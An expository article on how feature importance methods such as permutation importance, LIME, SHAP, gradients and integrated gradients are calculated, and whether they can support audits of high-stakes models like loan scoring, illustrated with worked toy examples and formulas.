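# Whether feature importance explanations can support audits of high-stakes machine-learning models

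## What auditors ask of a high-stakes model

A feature importance explanation is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to show how much each input counted towards the model's output. High-stakes models are those whose outputs affect a person's credit, health, liberty, work or benefits. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use them to help decide who gets a loan, extra care, a job interview or bail. Researchers developed feature importance methods because even the people who run these models often cannot tell by inspection why a model produced a particular output.

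Auditors are interested in the methods for the same reason. In an audit, someone accountable for the verdict examines a model to establish whether it has a stated property, such as not using race. Researchers disagree about how far importance scores can support such a verdict, and the answer depends largely on exactly what the auditor wants to know.

### One loan model, four questions

Suppose a bank trains a model on 50,000 loans it has made. For each borrower, the model uses six features, or input variables: income, monthly debt payments, credit score, length of credit history, home postcode, and a code for the branch that handled the application. It estimates the probability that the borrower will default, and the bank turns down anyone above 20%. An auditor may ask four questions about this model.

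Auditors ask whether the model uses a protected attribute, or a proxy for one. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. The bank's model has no field for race, but it does have one for postcode, and where people of different races live in different districts, the postcode carries much the same information. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) uses the same example, a home zip code that may stand in for race in loan rejections. The auditor has to establish that the postcode changes the model's output, and that it does so as a stand-in for race rather than for, say, local house prices.

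Auditors ask whether the model relies on a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. Yadav and colleagues mention pen marks on X-rays, which a lung cancer model might detect instead of the disease. For the bank, the spurious feature could be the branch code. If one branch signed up most of its borrowers shortly before the local factory closed, its code will predict default very well among the old loans but won't help the bank assess the next applicant.

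One question about a high-stakes model is how its output would change if one feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an applicant who wants to know whether a higher credit score would lower their predicted probability of default. The applicant is looking for recourse, meaning a change they could make that would alter the decision. The bank's staff might ask the same kind of question to check that a rise in income never counts against anyone.

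Auditors ask whether the reasons a bank gives to applicants are the true ones. Where the law requires a lender to explain a refusal, the letter may cite "too much existing debt". That reason is true only if the debt caused the refusal, and the bank has some motive to distort its reasons. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes a company that screens job applications and wants to look fair. The company controls both the model and the explanation method, so it can skew the explanations in its favour.

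Developers usually report test accuracy first, which is the share of correct predictions on past cases held back from training. It settles none of the four questions. The held-back loans come from the same bank and the same years as the training loans, so a branch code that happened to predict default in one set will predict it in the other, and a model that relies on the code will score better. A postcode proxy can raise accuracy in the same way if race and default were correlated in the old data. Each past borrower appears in the test data once, with one income and one credit score, so the data don't show the same person's outcome with a different income or score. The accuracy calculation doesn't use the refusal letters. A good result also doesn't identify which model the bank has, because one set of training data can produce many models that differ widely in fairness and robustness, as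 Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

Comparing approval rates between groups checks only a model's results. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The model counts debt more heavily against one and counts income more in the other's favor, but it approves both, so a check on outcomes finds nothing wrong.

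An explanation seems to provide what these figures leave out. If it gives a number for each feature, the auditor can look up the postcode and the branch code, and a number near zero would suggest that the model does not use that feature. The sign of the number for credit score may indicate whether an applicant should try to raise or lower it, and the auditor can compare the bank's letters with the features at the top of the list. Subhash, Chen and colleagues report in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that regulators see interpretable machine learning as a way to audit algorithms for safety and fairness, especially when the stakes are high.

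### Who audits, and what they can see

The bank's internal auditors can read the design documents, question the engineers and inspect the model. Published frameworks for internal audits assume this access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the social network from outside with only part of its code, shows how much of this access external auditors lack.

Hired outside auditors are independent of the bank but work under a contract with it, which determines what they may examine. New York City's Local Law 144 creates work for such auditors by barring employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's rules require selection rates and comparisons of those rates by sex and by race, normally from historical data. An auditor can calculate these from past records without running the tool.

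Regulators have no such contract and may have legal powers to demand access. Data protection authorities could in theory already conduct such audits, but according to *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), they may lack the resources and tend to choose other forms of investigation. Journalists, academics and campaign groups are also independent but don't have the regulators' legal powers.

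The people affected by a model's decisions see the least. An applicant knows what went into the form, what the bank decided, and any explanation it gave. In the UK and the EU, people can also ask an organisation for the data it holds on them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, treats this right as another source of evidence for outside audits. Applicants can pool what they have, perhaps with a charity organising them, but they still have only the cases that happened to come up.

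What each of these auditors can find out depends on the level of access, and four levels matter most.

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs has a record of decisions on cases that someone else chose, and the quality of that record affects the audit. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage. The auditor had only to estimate how far results differed between groups, which is one of the simplest audit tasks. They compared aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without those outputs. Common privacy protections, such as trimming or anonymising the individual records, could sharply raise the error rate.

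Free queries, or black-box access, let the auditor submit any application, real or invented, and see the model's output. The auditor can submit the same application twice, changing only the postcode, which is a comparison that no archive of past decisions can supply. Cen and Alur liken this access to crash-testing a car and argue that every auditor should have at least this much.

Training data show which groups the bank lent to in the past and which accidental cues the records contained. But because the same data could have produced different models, auditors cannot tell from the data alone what this model learned from them.

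An auditor with access to the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, can examine the calculation itself. Cen and Alur compare this to letting an inspector take a car apart as well as crash it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue for this level of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that explanations based only on queries are often unreliable.

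The benefit of deeper access seems to depend on the audit question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained another neural network to audit them by estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. Allowing up to 100 queries instead of 4 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was not too small. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it.

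The results differed when the auditing network had to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to some other input. With only yes-or-no predictions, the network did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It improved once it had access to the raw scores and inner layers. The classifiers had five inputs each, far fewer than many real credit models, so the amounts may not carry over, but the contrast between the two tasks probably does because it has a simple explanation.

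### Scores, explanations and empty regions

Suppose the bank's model puts one applicant's probability of default at 31%, against an average of 12% for all applicants. An explanation might divide the 19-point difference as follows: debt payments +11, income +6, postcode +4, credit history −2, and 0 for both the credit score and the branch. Each of these numbers is a feature importance score, also known as an attribution. Together they form a local explanation, because they concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population, with one score per feature. An auditor needs to know which kind they have been given. If the postcode decides the outcome for 200 people in one district and for nobody else, its global score may be tiny while its local scores for those 200 are large.

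Most methods in use are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished model without changing it. This suits an auditor, who wants to examine the model the bank actually runs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on inputs sampled around one case. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for splitting a payout. Both run the model on altered inputs and record how the output changes. The changes need a reference point, called the baseline, such as the 12% average above and the applicants it was calculated from. SHAP also needs a sample of data, and methods that use the model's gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each input) generally need access to its parameters.

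An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, whether or not it sounds sensible. A loan officer would accept "too much debt" as a reason for refusing a loan even if the model had actually based the refusal on the applicant's postcode.

Altering a model's inputs can produce combinations that don't occur in the data. A plot of the bank's 50,000 borrowers, with income on the horizontal axis and monthly debt payments on the vertical axis, would show a long cloud of dots rising from left to right, because people who earn more tend to borrow more. The top left corner would be empty, since the bank has no borrowers with combinations such as an income of 15,000 a year and debt payments of 4,000 a month.

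That corner is a sparse region, a part of the input space with few or no real cases. The model still returns a probability for any point there. Thousands of actual loans kept its predictions close to real outcomes inside the cloud, but none did so in the corner, so two models that agree about every real borrower may disagree there, with one putting the risk at 5% and the other at 95%.

Suppose we plot borrowers by income and debt payments, then take one with a high income and large payments and swap in someone else's low income. The borrower's point moves into an empty corner of the plot, away from the real data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example: measuring the importance of pregnancy by shuffling its values, in a model that also includes gender, requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Correlation between features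 creates these gaps, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) notes that such correlation is the norm in large observational data sets. The gaps are easy to see on a plot of two features, but a model with a hundred features has far more empty space, and nobody can plot it.

### When a score supports an audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an effective external audit to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. This suggests that a feature importance score supports an audit if it lets the auditor tell a model that has the property being audited from one that doesn't. A score can be stable, elegant and persuasive to a loan officer without meeting this standard.

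Suppose an auditor examines 100 loan models, 50 of which use the postcode as a proxy for race, and flags every model whose postcode importance score exceeds some cut-off. If the auditor flags 45 of the models that use the proxy and 5 of those that don't, the score is useful. If the auditor flags 25 of each, the score is no better than a coin flip. Statisticians call the share of proxy-using models that the test flags its sensitivity, and the share of other models that it clears its specificity. An auditor needs both, since flagging every model gives perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Bilodeau and colleagues apply these measures to importance scores in a strict form, which requires the test to work for every model under consideration, not just most of them. A regulator who expects lenders to look for loopholes has reason to want the strict form, though a bank checking its own honest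 work might settle for good average performance.

The two kinds of error also harm different people, and the auditor's starting presumption decides who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur observe that if the auditor presumes the bank complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the bank has no incentive to hand over information. If the auditor presumes the opposite, the bank has every reason to share it. The presumption also affects how the auditor reads a postcode score near zero. If the bank is already presumed compliant, the score changes nothing. Otherwise, the bank has to use the score to prove that the model ignores the postcode, and the score must then be much stronger evidence.

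Yadav and colleagues define the standard exactly for one property, which they call feature sensitivity. For example, two applications that differ only in postcode are a responsive pair if the model decides them differently, and the model is sensitive to postcode if any such pair exists. When asked whether the model is sensitive, a successful auditor must always answer "no" if there are no responsive pairs, and must answer "yes" with high probability if their share exceeds a chosen threshold. Without explanations, the auditor can test pairs at random, and needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching a model in which 1% of pairs are responsive.

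Explanations can greatly reduce an auditor's work under favourable conditions. If the model is linear (a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off) and the bank truthfully supplies the nearest application that would have gone the other way, the auditor needs only one query to check whether the postcode differs between the two applications. Another type of explanation, which marks out a region where the decision stays the same, doesn't help in the worst case, though it did save queries in their experiments. Neither type is a feature importance score, so the result is only a reason to take the general idea of auditing with explanations seriously.

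The definition also allows the pairs to lie anywhere on the sheet, including the empty corner. A model that responds to the postcode only for people who earn 15,000 and owe 4,000 a month therefore counts as sensitive, although this may never affect an applicant. Some auditors will want to know about it anyway, because next year's applicants may not look like last year's. Others will care only about people who could plausibly apply to the bank. Either position can be reasonable, but the auditor has to decide which inputs count before interpreting a score.

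## How feature importance scores are calculated

Different importance methods compare different model outputs, so they can give the same feature of the same model very different scores even when the arithmetic is correct.

A model with two inputs is enough to show this. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network whose output equals the sum of its inputs until that sum reaches 1, and then stays flat:

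$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

For a lender, $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be two warning signs, a recent missed payment and a court judgment over a debt, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The risk score is 0 if neither sign is present and 1, its maximum, if either or both are. Feature importance scores are meant to show how much each sign contributed to the score of an applicant with both signs, at (1,1), compared with a baseline applicant with neither, at (0,0).

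The most obvious way to test a sign's importance is to remove it and run the model again. Without the missed payment, the applicant moves to (0,1) and the score is still 1. Removing only the judgment also leaves the score at 1. By this test, neither sign matters, even though removing both would lower the score to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use this network to illustrate saturation, in which one input has already pushed the output to its limit, so changing the other has no effect.

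### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is a global method. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) traces it to work by Breiman in 2001. The auditor needs the model, a set of past loans with known outcomes, and a measure of error. They run the model on the real records and calculate its average error. Then they shuffle one column, such as the postcode, so that each borrower keeps their own income and debts but receives another borrower's postcode, and they run the model on all the altered records. The score is the increase in error, which *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) writes as

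$$\text{importance}_j = R\bigl(f(X^{\pi(j)})\bigr) - R\bigl(f(X)\bigr)$$

Here $X$ is the real data, $X^{\pi(j)}$ is the same data with column $j$ shuffled, and $R$ is the model's average error. If the auditor shuffles the postcodes and the average error of the bank's model rises from 0.080 to 0.091, the postcode has an importance of 0.011.

Fisher (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, describes measures of this kind as showing how much a variable contributes to a model's accuracy. A model can use a variable more than such a score indicates. For example, a branch code could raise some applicants' predictions and lower others' without changing the average error, and its score would then be near zero. Fisher also warns that a variable can matter a great deal to one accurate model and hardly at all to another, and proposes reporting the range of scores across all the models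 that predict well. Applied to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, this method gives a range for how much an accurate model of reoffending could rely on race or sex, which is somewhat useful when the actual model is secret.

We can't calculate permutation scores for the model with two warning signs without specifying the population of borrowers. Suppose half have neither sign and never default, and half have both and always default, so the model is always right. Shuffling the missed-payment column gives a missed payment to half of the people with neither sign, and the model wrongly assigns them the maximum risk. Half of the people with both signs lose their missed payment, but they still have the judgment, so their risk score doesn't change. A quarter of all predictions are now wrong, so the missed payment has an importance of 0.25, and by symmetry so does the judgment. All of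 these errors come from records with one sign but not the other, a combination that no borrower in this population has.

### LIME

LIME explains one prediction at a time and needs only queries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by describing the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. For a loan application, "absent" could mean that the baseline value replaces the applicant's own. The method switches off random selections of parts, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs. It chooses the slopes of $g$ to make this sum as small as possible:

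$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The squared term is the difference between the real model's output on an altered input $z$ and the linear model's output on $z'$, which lists the parts present in $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between $z$ and the original case $x$ grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly. The linear model's slopes are the importance scores, and the penalty $\Omega$ limits the number of features in the explanation so that a person can read it.

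In the two-sign example, the scores depend heavily on the width. The four possible inputs are both signs, either one alone, and neither. If LIME runs each input once, uses straight-line distance and has no penalty, the regression gives each sign a score of $1/(1 + e^{1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the width. The score is 0.02 at a width of 0.5, 0.27 at a width of 1, and 0.44 at a width of 2. The output is 1 on every input except (0,0), where it is 0. That input is the furthest from the applicant, so a narrow width gives it almost no weight and the fitted line is nearly flat. As the width grows, the score approaches one half.

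Nothing in the model determines which of these widths is correct. Ribeiro and colleagues chose theirs by hand, and acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled outputs and reporting that figure to the user with the scores. An auditor should want to see it, though it measures the fit only on the inputs LIME sampled, with the weights LIME used.

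Calculating the scores takes modest computation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered inputs. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took them about ten minutes.

### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide the difference between an applicant's prediction and the baseline average among the features. The procedure starts from the baseline average, fills in the applicant's real values one feature at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the average prediction.

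The applicant's probability of default was 31%, against an average of 12%. Filling in the debt payments first might raise the average prediction from 12% to 24%, and filling in the income might then raise it to 29%, so debt gets 12 points and income gets 5. With income first, income might get 7 points and debt 10. The order changes the points because the model's response to debt depends on income. The Shapley value averages each feature's points over every possible order, so it doesn't depend on any one order. Averaging these two orders gives the 11 points for debt and 6 for income in the applicant's explanation.

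Many orders share the same steps, so the usual formula groups them by subset:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out feature $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have replacement values. The difference in the last bracket is how much adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes that average. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are put in random order. For the bank's six features, each possible size of $S$, from none to all five of the others, gets one sixth of the total weight.

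The two warning signs, the missed payment and the judgment, can be added in two orders. In either order, the first sign raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each sign's average contribution is therefore one half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this rule to a wide audience under the name SHAP. They considered all explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number for each feature present, and proved that only the Shapley values meet three conditions:

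- The starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual prediction.
- A feature that is missing from the input gets a score of zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before whatever the other inputs are, its score does not fall.

The proof takes $v$ as given, but ordinary models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose replacement values. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the features in $S$, which means drawing replacements that are consistent with the values kept (conditional sampling). Because that is hard to calculate, they also allow treating the features as independent and drawing replacements without regard to the values kept (marginal sampling). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that the two kinds of sampling give the same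 Shapley values in general only if the features are independent. The SHAP value of a postcode can therefore depend on which kind the software used, so an auditor needs to know which it was to interpret the value.

SHAP and LIME are closely related. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if it covers every subset of features, drops the penalty and uses a particular set of weights. They called this version Kernel SHAP. LIME's usual weights are highest for inputs that keep nearly everything about the applicant. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so inputs that keep almost nothing get as much weight as inputs that keep almost everything, and those in the middle get the least. Kernel SHAP also forces the fitted line to match the model exactly at the baseline and at the applicant. For the two warning signs, these constraints make the scores add up to 1, and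 symmetry makes them equal at any width.

### The cost of an exact Shapley value

A model with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets of features, and the exact formula uses all of them. The bank's model has six features, so there are 64 subsets. If the software fills the gaps in each subset by averaging over 100 past borrowers, explaining one applicant takes up to 6,400 runs of the model, which is a small amount of computation. With 20 features, there are about a million subsets and up to about 100 million runs. With 30, there are over a billion subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

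For models built from decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact Shapley values without going through every subset of features. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. TreeSHAP needs access to the trees themselves, so an auditor who can only submit queries can't use it.

For other models, auditors have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature subsets. The estimators have improved a good deal since Kernel SHAP. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler et al., 2026) starts from the fact that a Shapley value depends only on the differences between the model's output for each subset and its output for the features that subset leaves out. Anything the two outputs have in common cancels out, which explains why the existing method of sampling subsets in such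 pairs works so well. The paper's estimator, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the combinations of features that matter most, then fits a regression that contains only terms relevant to those differences.

One comparison tested eleven estimators on eight problems with between 14 and 101 features, allowing about 100 evaluations of $v$ per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, and the lowest error on all four problems with 60 features or more. The largest problem had about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ subsets of features, and each estimator was allowed 11,126 evaluations. OddSHAP's mean squared error on it was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the next best estimator. Other estimators sometimes beat OddSHAP on the smaller problems.

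So the number of features is much less of an obstacle than it was, at least for an auditor who can run thousands of evaluations per applicant. But these errors measure how far an estimate is from the exact Shapley value for a given $v$, so a better estimator doesn't help an auditor who has the wrong $v$ or needs something other than a Shapley value.

### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The gradient of a model at one input is a list of slopes, one for each feature. The slope $\partial f / \partial x_j$ is the rate at which the output changes when feature $j$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay the same. The auditor supplies the model and one case, without having to choose a baseline, and standard neural network software computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. Each slope is per unit of its feature, so a slope per pound of income and a slope per point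 of credit score aren't comparable until they are put on a common scale. Gradients also don't suit models built from decision trees, because the output of these models changes in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

At the point (1,1), the sum of the two warning signs exceeds the limit, so a small change in either leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are therefore 0, which correctly describes the effect of small changes.

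Slopes can also be erratic. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, took an image that a network classified correctly and altered it so slightly that a person couldn't see the difference. The network's answer stayed the same, but the slopes for a single pixel changed substantially. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the slopes:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}_j(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

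"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of 10% to 20% of the range of the input values and reports little change in the results beyond 50 samples. These figures came from looking at the pictures, since there was no correct set of scores to compare the results with. That may be good enough for sharpening an image, but it's a weak basis for choosing a setting in an audit.

Suppose the inputs in the two-sign example can take any value, since SmoothGrad adds noise to them. The slope is 1 where the sum of the inputs is below 1 and 0 where it is above 1, so each sign's SmoothGrad score is the share of noisy copies whose sum falls below 1. That share is 0.08 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.24 when it is 1, and 0.36 when it is 2. At the recommended standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input range, the share is practically zero.

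These scores rise from 0 towards one half, as LIME's did. The similarity follows from a proof in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) that SmoothGrad and a version of LIME for continuous inputs give the same scores on average if both draw their altered inputs from the same bell curve. An auditor without access to gradients can therefore estimate SmoothGrad scores from queries alone, if the model returns its raw scores.

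### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by measuring slopes all the way from a baseline to the case, instead of only at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, draw a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, average the slope for each feature along it, and multiply by the distance that the feature has travelled:

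$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line, calculating one gradient at each. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. A loan model has no such obvious baseline, so an auditor might use an average borrower, or repeat the calculation with many past borrowers as baselines and average the results.

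The line for the two warning signs runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the model's output is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. The output's slope with respect to each sign is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$, where the output reaches its limit, and 0 after that. The average slope is one half and each sign's value changes by 1 along the line, so each sign gets a score of one half.

That answer depends on the baseline as much as on the applicant. Suppose the auditor compares the same applicant with someone who has a missed payment but no judgment, at (1,0). The output is 1 at both ends and everywhere in between, so both signs now score 0. SHAP also gives both signs 0 with this baseline. The model and the applicant are unchanged, and both calculations are correct.

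### Completeness and linearity

SHAP and integrated gradients share two properties that make them attractive for accounting. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose proofs about the limits of feature attribution rest on both, define them precisely. A method is complete if the scores for any input add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\,f(X)$$

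Here $\mu$ is the baseline, which may be one reference case or a whole population. The bank's explanation is complete because 11, 6, 4 and −2 add up to the 19 points between 31% and 12%. Plain gradients aren't complete. In the two-sign example, they add up to 0, although the output rose by 1. LIME's scores at a width of 1 add up to only 0.54.

Linearity concerns models without interactions between features, where the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. For such a model, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its function were the entire model. Suppose a model adds half a percentage point of risk for every 100 of monthly debt payments, whatever the applicant's other details. An applicant who pays 1,200 a month, against an average of 700, gets a SHAP score of 2.5 percentage points for debt. Nothing else about the applicant affects that score, and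 most people would agree that it is correct.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader version of linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its scores should be the same weighted sum of those models' scores. Plain gradients also have this property, but integrated gradients differ from them by satisfying completeness.

Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. Moving from a baseline of (0,0) to (1,3) raises the output from 0 to 1, so the scores must add up to 1. Integrated gradients give all of it to the first input, because that input is the smaller one at every point along the line from the baseline. Shapley values give half to each, because changing either input alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues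 concede that preferring one split seems "somewhat subjective".

### Which question each score answers

The applicant with two warning signs now has several correct sets of scores. They differ because each measures something different, and some require more access to calculate than others.

| Method | Access needed | Score for each sign | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | Queries | 0 | Would the output change if only this sign were absent? |
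| Permutation importance | Queries, plus cases with known outcomes | 0.25, for the population described above | How much more often is the model wrong when this column is scrambled? |
| LIME | Queries | Between 0 and 0.5, depending on the width | How steep is the best linear fit to the model around this applicant? |
| SHAP | Queries, plus baseline data | 0.5 | How much does this sign add to the output, averaged over every order of adding features? |
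| Gradient | Gradients | 0 | What would a tiny change in this sign do? |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | Between 0 and 0.5, depending on the noise | What would a tiny change do, averaged over noisy copies of the applicant? |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients, plus a baseline | 0.5 | How much of the rise builds up through this sign on a straight line from the baseline? |

An applicant who asks whether clearing the court judgment would help needs the first row, which shows that it would not. A SHAP score of 0.5 could wrongly suggest that it would. But the first row would mislead an auditor who asks whether the model uses court judgments at all, because the score there is zero even though a court judgment can raise an applicant's risk from the minimum to the maximum. Integrated gradients and SHAP do show that the model uses the feature here, as long as the baseline is someone with neither sign.

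An auditor without access to the model's parameters can still estimate a slope by changing one feature slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the feature. This works only if the model returns raw scores, because a small change in a feature will almost always leave an "approve" or "refuse" decision the same.

### When methods disagree about a real prediction

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict diabetes on the Pima Indians data set, a standard set of patient records. They explained one positive prediction with four methods, which gave different scores. Plain gradients ranked the diabetes pedigree function, a measure of family history, as the most important feature. SHAP ranked glucose first and gave body mass index (BMI) a negative score, so the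 patient's weight appeared to count against a diabetes diagnosis. LIME and integrated gradients both gave glucose and BMI positive scores, but LIME gave insulin a negative score, while integrated gradients gave a notable negative score to blood pressure.

A doctor who wanted to know whether the patient's weight contributed to the prediction would conclude from SHAP that it did not, and from LIME and integrated gradients that it did. Rawal and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's behaviour on altered inputs unlike any real patient, but a difference of baseline could produce the same disagreement over BMI even in a very simple model. Suppose each point of BMI adds one percentage point of risk, and the patient has a BMI of 28 where the average is 32. For this same straight-line relationship, SHAP, which compares the patient with the average, gives −4, integrated gradients with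 a baseline of zero give +28, and the slope is +1.

One illustrative prediction can't show how common such conflicts are. Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the features are ranked in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

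Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, the same way of replacing features and the same sampling. Otherwise it reflects those choices. They don't regard such disagreement as evidence that some of the methods are broken. The two-sign example supports their argument, since every score in it follows from a definition. They propose a checklist of settings to report with every set of scores.

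Auditors need to know the settings used to calculate a score, because different causes can produce the same score. A bank may report a score of zero for postcode because its model ignores postcodes, or because the bank used a narrow LIME width, took a gradient at a point where the output had levelled off, or chose a baseline applicant from the same postcode.

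## Why the scores depend on inputs that rarely or never occur

To explain one decision by the bank's six-feature model, SHAP uses 64 subsets of the features. For 62 of them, the model receives a hybrid, with some values from the applicant and the rest from past borrowers. Permutation importance also produces hybrids when it shuffles a column. If the features are unrelated, most hybrids look like people who might apply for a loan, but when features are related, many hybrids fall in regions with few training cases, where the model extrapolates.

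Mase, Owen and Seiler point out in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data* that some of these inputs are unlikely, while others are physically or even logically impossible. Shuffling the columns of a data set can create retired children, or people who finished high school before they were born. The score is an average that includes the model's outputs for such people.

### Two features that always agree

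A small example shows how much the scores can depend on a model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Suppose a lender's model has two features, a protected attribute A and the applicant's district Z, which is a proxy for A. Both are coded 0 or 1. In the lender's records the two always agree, so half of the borrowers have (A, Z) = (0,0) and half have (1,1). The model gives the first half a risk of 0 and the second half a risk of 1. It also returns an output for each combination that no borrower has, $a$ at (1,0) and $b$ at (0,1).

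| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0 (half the borrowers) | $b$ (nobody) |
| A = 1 | $a$ (nobody) | 1 (half the borrowers) |

Now take a borrower at (1,1) and calculate SHAP scores with marginal sampling, which ignores the kept value when it draws the missing one. SHAP needs the average prediction for each subset of features:

- With neither feature kept, it is the average over all borrowers, $\tfrac{1}{2}$.
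- With A kept at 1, Z is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so the average is $(a+1)/2$.
- With Z kept at 1, it is $(1+b)/2$ by the same reasoning.
- With both kept, it is the borrower's own prediction, 1.

If A comes first, it raises the average from $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to $(a+1)/2$, a gain of $a/2$. If A comes second, it raises the average from $(1+b)/2$ to 1, a gain of $(1-b)/2$. The SHAP score is the mean of the two gains, and the same steps give the score for Z:

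$$\phi_A = \frac{1 + a - b}{4}, \qquad \phi_Z = \frac{1 + b - a}{4}$$

The two scores always add up to one half, the gap between this borrower's risk and the average. The real borrowers determine that total, but the split between A and Z depends entirely on $a - b$, which comes from the two cells that contain no borrowers.

| What the model calculates | $a$ | $b$ | Score for A | Score for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
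| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Z alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The average of A and Z | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All five models give the same output as one another for each recorded person, so an auditor with the lender's complete archive could not tell them apart. Yet the protected attribute can get any score from 0 to 0.5. An auditor who flagged every model with a score above 0.2 would clear the model in the second row and flag the other four.

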